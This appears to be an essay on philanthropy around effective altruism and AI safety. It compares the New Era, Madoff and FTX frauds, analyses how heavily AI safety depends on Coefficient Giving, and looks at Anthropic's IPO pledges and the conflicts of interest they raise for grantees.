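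Merkin's lawyers also produced documents showing that he had told Yeshiva in 2001 and 2002 about his conflict over Ascot, including his fees. If the documents are accurate, the trustees knew about the conflict and left the money where it was. Declaring a conflict, which EV now requires of its trustees, achieves little unless the other trustees act on it. The federation's rule was stricter because it did not depend on anyone acting on a disclosure.

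### Why trust within a group helps a fraudster

Members of a group talk to one another often, share values and assume that someone like them will behave as they would. A fraudster who has convinced a few members therefore gains the trust of many more, most of whom have checked nothing themselves. *Affinity fraud and trust within financial markets* describes how a fraud that begins with personal trust can then move into dealings between organisations with no personal connection to the fraudster. New Era spread this way, from Bennett's friends to the University of Pennsylvania. *The optics of fraud* adds that shared affiliations can weaken an institution's usual checks.

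The best statistical evidence comes from *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015), which covers 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. About 11% targeted family or friends, 10% people of the same religion and 7% people of the same ethnic background. Schemes with such links lasted significantly longer, perhaps because the victims kept trusting the operator, but they did not raise significantly more money. The factor that best explained the amount raised was whether the operator paid people to recruit victims. Bennett did this openly, and Merkin's fees gave him a similar incentive to bring in investors, whether or not he suspected fraud.

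Deason and colleagues could study only schemes that the SEC caught, so their data omit any fraud that a loyal group kept hidden for good. They also found more schemes in American states where people say they trust strangers, but this result was weak and could easily be due to chance. A later survey of 1,030 people, *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization*, found that religious people, and to a lesser extent trusting people, were more likely to choose an investor from their own group. Choosing an investor in a survey is much easier than handing over savings, so the result is weak evidence of how many would do so in practice.

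FTX only partly fits this pattern. Alameda drew on EA for staff and money, as an affinity fraud would, but the fraud began only later, and most of its victims, FTX's customers, had no link to the movement. People who trusted Bankman-Fried partly because of his reputation in EA were often outside the movement themselves.

### Charities that invest and charities that receive

New Era and Madoff took charities' money, whereas FTX gave charities money taken from its customers. This changes who benefits from an inquiry. Suppose a financier has a 5% chance of being a fraud, and a charity could spend $20,000 on an inquiry that would expose half of all frauds. If the charity is about to deposit $1 million with him, the inquiry saves it $25,000 on average, which is more than it costs. If he is about to give the charity $1 million, the charity loses money only if someone later makes it repay. If that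 happens in one fraud out of five, the inquiry saves the charity only $5,000 on average, so a charity that considers only its own finances will skip it, even though the owners of the stolen money still lose the full $1 million.

As Kaufman argued, a large charity that has publicly tied itself to a donor has more to lose, but a researcher with a small Future Fund grant had little reason to investigate FTX.

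The duty to check also differs. Trustees who invest must protect the charity's own assets, while those who accept a gift must consider whether they might have to return it but have no similar legal responsibility for the donor's customers. Refusing the money would have done little for FTX's customers unless the charity had also told people why, since Bankman-Fried could have given it to someone else.

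The moral duty to investigate a donor is much stronger for anyone who vouches for him, because strangers may rely on the endorsement when they invest their savings. On this view, MacAskill and 80,000 Hours, who publicly praised Bankman-Fried, had more reason to investigate him than a university group that quietly accepted a grant. It is hard to say how many customers chose FTX because of its founder's charitable reputation, but that reputation was part of how the company presented itself.

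In the New Era fraud, charities were both investors and recipients. By 1995 many had received doubled gifts, which other charities had unknowingly paid for. The bankrupt foundation asked more than 1,000 recipients to return about $84.4 million. The University of Pennsylvania would return $2.48 million, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn to return $2.48 million to New Era* (1996). WorldVenture, a Christian relief organisation, spent years paying back millions. According to Smith, many others returned only what they had not yet spent.

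WorldVenture's president at the time, Hans Finzel, told Smith that the organisation had grown to depend on New Era. When it asked who the anonymous donors were, it was told the money would stop if it looked into them. Nobody has reported such a direct threat from the Future Fund. But New Era's depositors had their own money at risk, which gave them more reason to ask questions than FTX's grantees had, and the hope of more money still kept some of them from asking.

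### Who raised the alarm

Few of the people who suspected something was wrong were close to the fraudster. Harry Markopolos, an analyst who had worked for a rival firm, wrote to the SEC several times starting in 2000 about Madoff's impossible returns. The attorney general also alleged that Merkin's associates and some of his investors had warned him, and that he had not questioned Madoff.

| | New Era | Madoff | FTX |
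|---|---|---|---|
| Who had doubts | Meyer, an accountant at a college that took part | Outside analysts and, allegedly, people around Merkin | Former Alameda colleagues, mostly in EA |
| Closeness to the group | Worked for a member institution, but was a newcomer with no tie to Bennett | Mostly professional contacts or strangers | Very close, until they left in 2018 |
| What they had | Tax filings and a sum that did not add up | Returns too steady to be real, and secretive operations | First-hand reports of dishonesty, but none of theft |
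| What brought it down | A lender called in its loan as the press closed in | Withdrawals during the 2008 crash | A leaked balance sheet, then withdrawals |
| A check that would have worked | Paying into an escrow account | Requiring an independent firm to hold the investments | Confirming deposits with the banks and examining both companies' books |

In all three cases, the man who told people what they owned also held the assets, or controlled the company that did. Madoff's own firm carried out most of Ascot's trades and held over 99% of its investments, according to the attorney general, so his statements were the only evidence that the investments existed. Without judging his character, an investor could have asked for an independent firm to hold the investments and walked away if he refused.

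A reporter who had never met Meyer could check his figures, whereas the former Alameda staff who criticized Bankman-Fried could offer mostly their own word. But they had worked with Bankman-Fried, while Meyer had never dealt with Bennett. They also took their concerns to people who knew Bankman-Fried personally, so EA's leaders had a better chance than most of Bennett's or Madoff's victims to learn what kind of man they were dealing with.

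Judging by these cases, EA was not unusual in trusting a respected member or in taking his success as an answer to his critics. Evangelical colleges and a major university did the same with their own money. But Biola and UJA-Federation did better without uncovering a fraud, so EA's members cannot fairly claim that nobody could have. Biola would not hand its money to a man whose accounts it could not check, and the federation did not let its advisers direct its money.

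## AI safety's reliance on Coefficient Giving

UJA-Federation limited what any one adviser could do with its money. AI safety has no board that could set such a rule for all its separate organisations, and since FTX failed the field has relied mostly on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and there is no sign of anything wrong with it. But a field with one main funder can get into trouble without fraud if its donors change their minds.

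### Who pays for the field

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the grantmaker had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

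*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, published by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, gives the fullest public comparison with other funders. These figures come from its 1 November 2026 edition, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
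| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

On these numbers, Coefficient gave 72% of the money in 2025 and will give 54% in 2026. The 2025 figure is probably a little high because it includes $85 million from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. With Coefficient's own total of $351 million, its share would be 69%. Some of the other funders' totals are also too high. For example, only about 86% of SFF's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

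The figures for 2026 are much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that it has since taken down, and its current pages give no target for 2026. Coefficient's total is made up of commitments, some of which cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

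Some funders that appear to be alternatives to Coefficient also distribute Moskovitz's money. For years SFF was Jaan Tallinn's fund and the main alternative to Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. In 2026 Moskovitz joined it as a second donor and supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main round. BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient and has taken over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million.

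### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each participant's share. If five funders supply 60%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% of a field's money, the index is 0.60² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05², or 0.405. This is also the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. When all funders are the same size, the index is one divided by their number, so this field is as concentrated as one with about 2.5 equal funders (1 ÷ 0.405).

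The same calculation on the bulletin's figures gives the following.

| | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.405 | 2.5 |
| AI safety, 2025 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| AI safety, 2026, as expected | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| AI safety, 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation and with Longview at $75 million | 0.47 | 2.1 |

So the field probably became less concentrated in 2026, but how much less depends largely on two funders whose plans are uncertain. (The last row uses Longview's 2025 total across all its causes, which was over $75 million.) Counting all Coefficient funding as Moskovitz's and adding his gifts to SFF and Lightcone Commons raises the 2026 index only to about 0.35, since those gifts are small compared with $1 billion.

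The index has a serious limitation as a measure of safety. If Coefficient closed, the index for the remaining twelve funders would fall to about 0.18, which looks much healthier, but the field would have lost more than half its money. The others would have to more than double their giving to replace it, and they would need staff to do so. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff who work on AI safety grants at these thirteen funders.

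The field's average can also hide how dependent each organisation is. If one donor pays for ten groups and another pays for ten different groups, the field's index is 0.5, but every group relies on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Support Us*, which lists its larger donations, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from SFF in October 2026, a ratio of about 50 to one. Although SFF gave away $64 million that year, it could hardly make up the loss if Coefficient stopped funding Epoch.

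The biggest omission from all these totals is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If, say, they spent as much in 2026 as all thirteen funders together, Coefficient's share would drop from 54% to 27%. That money is a good alternative for a researcher looking for a job, but a much worse one for a group that tests the companies' models or argues for regulating them, because the group would depend on the companies it is meant to judge.

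The totals also leave out governments, including the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the British government. The backers of its Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so even this public programme draws partly on company money. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power it values at $250 million over five years. *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (Cummings, 2026) describes Humanity AI, a five-year fund through which ten large American foundations aim to make AI serve people and communities. Little of that money may go to what Coefficient would call AI safety, but some grantees could probably apply to both Humanity AI and Coefficient.

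### The Good Ventures withdrawal

Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money through their foundation, Good Ventures, largely on Coefficient's advice. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new ones. It said that the exits made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and less than 10% of any one focus area. Working on so many things had stretched its leaders too thin, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures apologised to the grantees and said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work and was not made by Open Philanthropy's staff.

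Neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping. Later that year, a question on the EA Forum, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, received several answers.

| Who lost support | For what | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project, 80–90% reliant on Open Philanthropy | Less painful slaughter of farmed shrimp | The Navigation Fund, to the end of 2026 |
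| Wild Animal Initiative | Welfare of wild animals | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Insects, shrimp and wild animals and, by its own guess, digital minds | The Navigation Fund for the insect work, through 2026; little that was secure for the rest |
| Scientists studying insects | Whether insects can suffer | A new foundation, which had replaced only part of the money |
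| Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong | Building the rationalist community | Nothing on the same scale |

Most of this work was about animals, but two of the exits affected AI safety. One was from research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally), and the other was from support for the rationalists, a loose community interested in reasoning and AI risk that overlaps with EA. Lightcone had started losing funding earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records an "exit grant" of $370,000 for the organisation's work outside LessWrong, alongside $2.6 million for LessWrong and new projects.

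This was much easier on grantees than the FTX collapse. The Shrimp Welfare Project's grant ran until the end of 2025, which gave it about 18 months to find another donor, whereas the Future Fund's grantees had days. Nobody had to return any money. But three of the groups moved to the same replacement donor, whose commitments to them ended at the same time. The Navigation Fund had also once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, does not seem to have materialised.

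People still argue about why Good Ventures did it. Moskovitz answered critics on the EA Forum. He said that money felt almost unlimited but attention, energy and political influence did not, and that every grant used some of them because the public held him responsible for whatever his grantees did. He did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He also worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He objected when people reduced these concerns to public relations.

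Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought reputation explained most of it. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that afterwards a project had to pose an *obviously* low risk to that reputation. He claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff no longer had enough contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided and read out a written response from Open Philanthropy. One listener, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought that Moskovitz objected morally to some views in the rationalist community and did not want to be responsible for funding them.

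The listener's reading fits Moskovitz's own words better than Habryka's does, although the two motives often lead to the same refusals. The motive matters less to grantees than how suddenly the change came and how little they could find out about it. Moskovitz said he had decided to explain less because explanations led to further attacks. That is understandable for someone answering critics in his spare time, but it left organisations guessing whether they would lose funding next.

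Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. By October 2025 it was again willing to support work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-leaning AI policy groups. In July 2026 Habryka named Moskovitz as one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform, and expected about $5 million from him for the first round. Habryka's public criticism evidently had not ended all dealings between them.

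### Bad money and strong opinions

People often cite FTX as the reason AI safety needs more donors. The danger at FTX was that the money could vanish or turn out to be stolen. With Good Ventures, the danger is that an honest and solvent donor's views determine which work goes ahead and perhaps what people feel free to say. Precautions against one danger don't necessarily help with the other.

| Precaution | If the donor's money fails or is tainted | If the donor's views narrow the field |
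|---|---|---|
| Checking where the money came from | Helps | Does nothing |
| Keeping several months' pay in reserve | Buys time | Buys time |
| Adding donors with similar views and unrelated fortunes | Helps | Helps little |
| Publishing what the donor will not fund | Does nothing | Lets other donors fill the gaps |

The table also suggests why the FTX case is a poor argument against Coefficient in particular. Coefficient's money comes from a fortune that began at Facebook, a company whose accounts have been public for years. Its influence over ideas is a more reasonable worry, though there seems to be no published survey of its grantees that measures it.

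In the 2024 discussion, Habryka described colleagues who had become afraid to speak or act freely. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, and said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. His admission is some direct evidence of the effect, but he was relying on a critic's account, and neither man said how many people had held back or from what.

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy in the United States. He wrote that Open Philanthropy passed such proposals to other donors and had millions available for them, but lacked good proposals. Habryka replied that there were few proposals partly because founders knew that the field's main funder would not support them. The disagreement is hard to settle because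 one would expect a shortage of applicants under either explanation. Good Ventures' change of policy in 2025 should help if founders have heard about it.

Muehlhauser also had evidence that grantees were independent. He wrote that several regularly criticised the leading AI companies in their official publications, which Open Philanthropy had collected examples of, and that many senior staff at other grantees criticised the companies too. Grantees often argued for opposite policies, and Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic assumptions about AI. The examples show that grantees could criticise the companies, but criticising the funder is riskier. Habryka guessed that attacking Moskovitz publicly would make a grant from Good Ventures less likely.

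The clearest recent case of a funder reacting to what someone said involves SFF, the main alternative to Coefficient. On 3 October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, SFF said that he had made public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The bulletin does not quote the statements or include a reply from Wentworth, so readers can't judge from it whether the decision was fair. SFF's donors were probably within their rights, as few people would want to fund someone whose statements disturbed them. But the case makes it hard to argue that having more funders like SFF would let grantees speak freely, rather than mainly giving them more places to apply.

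Funders can also shape a field without anyone feeling pressure. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, encourages its strongest grantees to grow, and considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. In September it invited founders to propose new ones, with up to $200 million or more for those that succeed. An idea that its 43 AI grantmakers find unpromising may never become an organisation, and a survey of grantees would not show this. Somebody has to choose, though, and the grantmakers could be right about which ideas are promising.

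Coefficient has tried to remove one obvious source of bias, its own financial interests. It sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in them and would give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. A grant to a group pressing for stricter AI laws will therefore not usually cost Coefficient money on those investments. The policy doesn't address any bias that comes from the grantmakers' opinions.

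### Whether one careful funder checks more

The best defence of the present arrangement is that a large professional grantmaker can investigate more thoroughly than many small ones. Coefficient has 217 staff, 119 of whom work on grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one person for the $40 million it expects to give in 2026. Smaller funders often rely on part-time judges. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) describes SFF's latest round, in which each judge was meant to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or at most nine minutes each before allowing time for discussion. The blogger thezvi, who was one of the judges, spent longer and still thought that "the process was clearly breaking down".

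Due diligence is also easier with a single large donor. A charity that receives $1 million from one donor has to check where one donor's money came from, but if twenty people give the same total, it has to check all twenty or, more likely, accept most of the gifts unchecked because each falls below its threshold. Effective Ventures, for example, now checks donors who give more than $50,000, so a charity with the same rule would check none of twenty people who each gave exactly that.

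Coefficient Giving has been speeding up its grantmaking. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the person who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation, and most of the catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million it has ever made were in 2026. Oehlsen wrote that staff time was the main thing stopping it from doing more.

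If the 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams handle $1 billion in 2026, that is about $23 million each. At the FTX Future Fund, five people gave away more than $160 million in under nine months, or about $32 million each, with help from more than 100 outside regrantors. The comparison is rough because much of Coefficient's money goes to groups it has funded for years and doesn't need to investigate from scratch, such as Redwood Research, which received over $70 million for two years. Still, "one careful funder" described Open Philanthropy in 2023 better than it describes Coefficient today. That change may be justified if Oehlsen is right that very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, since delaying useful work by six months for a thorough inquiry also does harm.

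Coefficient's care in choosing grantees protects the donor's money from bad grantees, but the danger at FTX came from the donor. Even if Coefficient investigated every applicant perfectly, the field would be just as vulnerable to Good Ventures changing its mind about funding it.

### Ways to spread the funding

Moskovitz has said that when FTX arrived he felt the field was starting to have several large funders, and that after it collapsed he again became preoccupied with the lack of them. In 2024 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called the reliance on one funder a structural risk. Both want other donors to share the work, so the difficulty has mostly been finding donors and agreeing on how they should decide what to fund.

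Coefficient Giving's own approach is to advise other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the previous year's sum and roughly a fifth of its giving across all causes. This offers real protection if the Moskovitz fortune shrinks. It does less to widen the range of ideas that get funded, because the same staff make the recommendations. However, Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that the other donors to catastrophic-risk work turned down most of his colleagues' suggestions.

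Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* lets donors disagree about what to fund. Each donor ranks the projects they want to support and decides how much each should get, or hands some of their money to evaluators whose judgement they trust. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $4 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 four to one, so the larger donor pays $80,000 and the smaller donor pays $20,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

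If the first donor drops out before the round closes, the second can still fund the whole $150,000, taking the $80,000 from the projects at the bottom of their list. This protects projects that both donors rate highly, but the pool has still lost four-fifths of its money, and many lower-ranked projects would get nothing. No donor can block another's grant, so a donor in Moskovitz's position could decline to support a group without deciding whether it survives.

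As of November 2026, the platform expected its first round to distribute about $45 million, but it had not published the results. The platform has weaknesses familiar from FTX. Many of its fifteen evaluators are well-known figures in the rationalist and EA communities, so several donors may end up relying on the same circle's opinions. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money given on their recommendations, which rewards them for attracting donors and gives them little reason to ask where a donor's money came from.

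Another suggestion in the 2024 discussion was for Good Ventures to endow an independent grantmaker with an irrevocable lump sum, so that the field would keep a funder even if the donor changed his mind. Moskovitz said he had once proposed something similar, but his team had persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible for the grants anyway. For example, he said, people in San Francisco had blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because a group he had funded for unrelated work later backed the man. He said he might return to the idea if several large funders never emerged.

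Newer foundations are already diversifying AI safety's funding. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, says that none of them dominates, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. A German investor, Jan Beckers, has committed €50 million over three to seven years through a foundation in Berlin. Both are small next to the OpenAI Foundation, which would be the field's second-largest funder in 2026 if its spending matches the bulletin's forecast. thezvi expects much more money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. All these sources would make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz, but a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink several of the new fortunes at once, just as the collapse of FTX shrank the fortunes of all four Future Fund donors.

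## Anthropic as investment, employer and source of donations

FTX put far more money into Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, than into all its AI safety grants. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away many times Bankman-Fried's peak net worth. Seven people founded the company in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president.

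### FTX's stake in the company

FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 or 2022 (accounts differ on the year). Reports of the later sale don't mention votes or a seat on Anthropic's board, so it is unclear what influence, if any, the stake gave Bankman-Fried.

After the bankruptcy the shares belonged to the estate. A judge approved a sale in February 2024, after the estate compromised with a group of customers who had objected, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A month later the estate filed to sell most of the stake for $884 million. The biggest buyer, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi government, took nearly $500 million of the shares, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, took nearly $100 million (Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*). Unchained, a crypto news site, lists the Ford Foundation among the other buyers and quotes an estimate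 that the price valued Anthropic at about $16.6 billion, up from $6.3 billion when FTX invested. Minfin puts the estate's total proceeds from the stake at $1.34 billion. That is about 13% of what the estate had paid out by October 2026.

If the estate had kept its Anthropic stake, it would have been worth about $45 billion when Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, even if new share issues had cut it from 8% to 3%. That is several times what FTX owed its customers. It does not support Bankman-Fried's claim that FTX could always have repaid everyone, because customers wanted their money in November 2022, when nobody would have paid anything like that for the shares. Under the appeals court's ruling, he committed the fraud when he moved the deposits, whatever he did with them afterwards.

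### What the founders and staff have promised

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Canelakes explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that the promised giving comes from separate sources, some much firmer than others. The values below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The employee figures are based on TechCrunch's estimates.

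| Source | Value | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion | The company has already put in the shares | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $21 billion | Depends on employees keeping their pledges | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The company's match for those pledges | about $49 billion | The company has reserved the shares | When the employees give |
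| The founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $118 billion | Not legally binding | Mostly late 2027 |

Anthropic matches share donations three to one for long-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to one, which suggests that longer-serving staff pledged roughly two-thirds of the stock. Other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for matching, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Those shares and the Public Benefit Fund together make up about 8% of the company.

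The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has already sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth roughly $280 million at $83 a share. Their sales total nearly $2 billion, slightly more than the thirteen funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

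The value of all these promises depends on one share price. In January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported the founders' pledge, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so the 80% that the seven pledged was worth about $21 billion. At the November sale price the same pledge was worth $112 billion, and it could lose value as quickly. Excluding the founders' pledge, each $1 change in the share price changes the promised total by about $1.6 billion, and the price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading.

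Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and Anthropic has said the fund may also pay some groups of people directly. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that a good part of the employees' money will go to AI safety and to organisations associated with EA. If a tenth of their pledges and the match went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $700 million a year. This is less than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, but more than any other funder commits.

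Some people are already planning around this money. Jeff Kaufman, who wrote about the professional investors in FTX, argued in December 2025 that a dollar given now is worth more than a dollar given after the Anthropic money arrives, and said he would probably time his own donations accordingly. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Coefficient raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. Giving early is reasonable for a donor spending his own money. It would be riskier for a charity to hire staff based on a pledge, as EV's projects did when they spent FTX grants before receiving them. Even if an employee kept a promise to give 100,000 shares, the gift would be worth $8.8 million at the November price but $4 million at $40 a share.

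The delay could also be long. Many employees will pass their shares to donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity where the donor gives up the money at once but recommends grants from it later. American law sets no deadline for paying out the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thought people in AI might feel more urgency.

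### The case for taking the money

Many who welcome the money think the need is too great to be selective about it. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of EA, told the Associated Press that the money was a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, head of Wild Animal Initiative, one of the groups that lost support when Good Ventures withdrew in 2024, expects new donors for animal causes. He said people in EA had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. That lesson could also apply to AI safety groups, since their field still gets more than half its money from Coefficient.

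Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised EA harshly, told Transformer for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that he expected most employees to honour their pledges. He said he would be "very enthusiastic" if they used the money to improve their own industry, which they know better than anyone. He was less confident that people paid by a company could hold it to account, and thought AI companies would struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide rules.

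Anthropic justifies its giving by pointing to its status as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. Daniela Amodei says this status helps outsiders understand the company's intentions and hold it to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*. Dario Amodei has presented the founders' pledge as a response to the danger that AI will concentrate wealth until it breaks society. He also finds it sad that many rich people in tech now see philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless", according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Critics reply that AI companies use donations to win goodwill from a public worried about their products. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, doubts that a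 company's legal form guarantees anything without better regulation.

Even if Anthropic donates to win goodwill, a bed net it pays for will still stop mosquitoes. The motive matters more when the recipient's work is to judge the company. Praise for the donations mostly leaves out this part of the problem.

### Who is close to whom

Holden Karnofsky is the clearest link between Anthropic and Coefficient, the field's main funder. He co-founded Coefficient and GiveWell, is married to Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic, where he led the work on its latest safety policy. He was also one of the three EA leaders who, according to TIME's sources, heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018 (he did not respond to TIME). Anthropic's prospectus discloses part of this connection to investors by counting his options and stock units in his wife's holding.

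Transformer, which reports on AI policy, found many other ties between Anthropic and EA. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark and researcher Amanda Askell have all taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of their income. Askell was once married to MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from EA, but nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

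Moskovitz and Tuna also invested in Anthropic early on. A spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether the shares will pay for AI safety grants. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's article includes no reply from Coefficient. The transfer is some evidence against a purely financial motive, and Coefficient's grantmakers may simply disagree with PauseAI's methods.

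Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and that Longview and Kaufman have given money to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It is hard to find anyone who knows this field well and has no connection to its funders.

Groups that might receive money from Anthropic's staff have adopted very different rules. Transformer reported the policies below in March 2026, except for the one at Astralis.

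| Organisation | What it does | Money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center | Supports journalism about AI | Refuses money from the companies and, for now, from their employees |
| Astralis | Funds AI safety work | Refuses money from major companies and their employees |
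| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from employees |

Transformer expected Astralis to benefit from the new money, but Astralis's rule seems to prevent that. METR told Transformer that it is stricter in practice than its written rule and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The rule would still let an Anthropic engineer who has nothing to do with METR's work donate.

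Intermediaries make any such rule harder to apply. Suppose Anthropic's staff put $120 million into a pooled fund of $200 million, and the fund gives $10 million to a group that tests Anthropic's models. About $6 million of that grant came from Anthropic's staff, though none of them gave to the group directly. Pooling helps because no single employee can cut off the grant. But the fund's managers will know where most of their money comes from, and they may become cautious about upsetting those donors even if the group does not.

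A charity can also have a stake in Anthropic's success without any contact with the company's staff. At the November price, employees' pledges and the company's match are worth about $70 billion. If a tenth of that goes to AI safety, a critical report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the field about $350 million. No single group would lose much of that, and most critical reports don't move share prices. But people who find a serious fault in an Anthropic model might have to publish findings that reduce their colleagues' funding.

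The company also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and by March its employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who favour AI safety laws. Many safety organisations want the same laws, and having the company as an ally on these issues may make it harder for them to notice or mention where they disagree with it.

### How Anthropic differs from FTX

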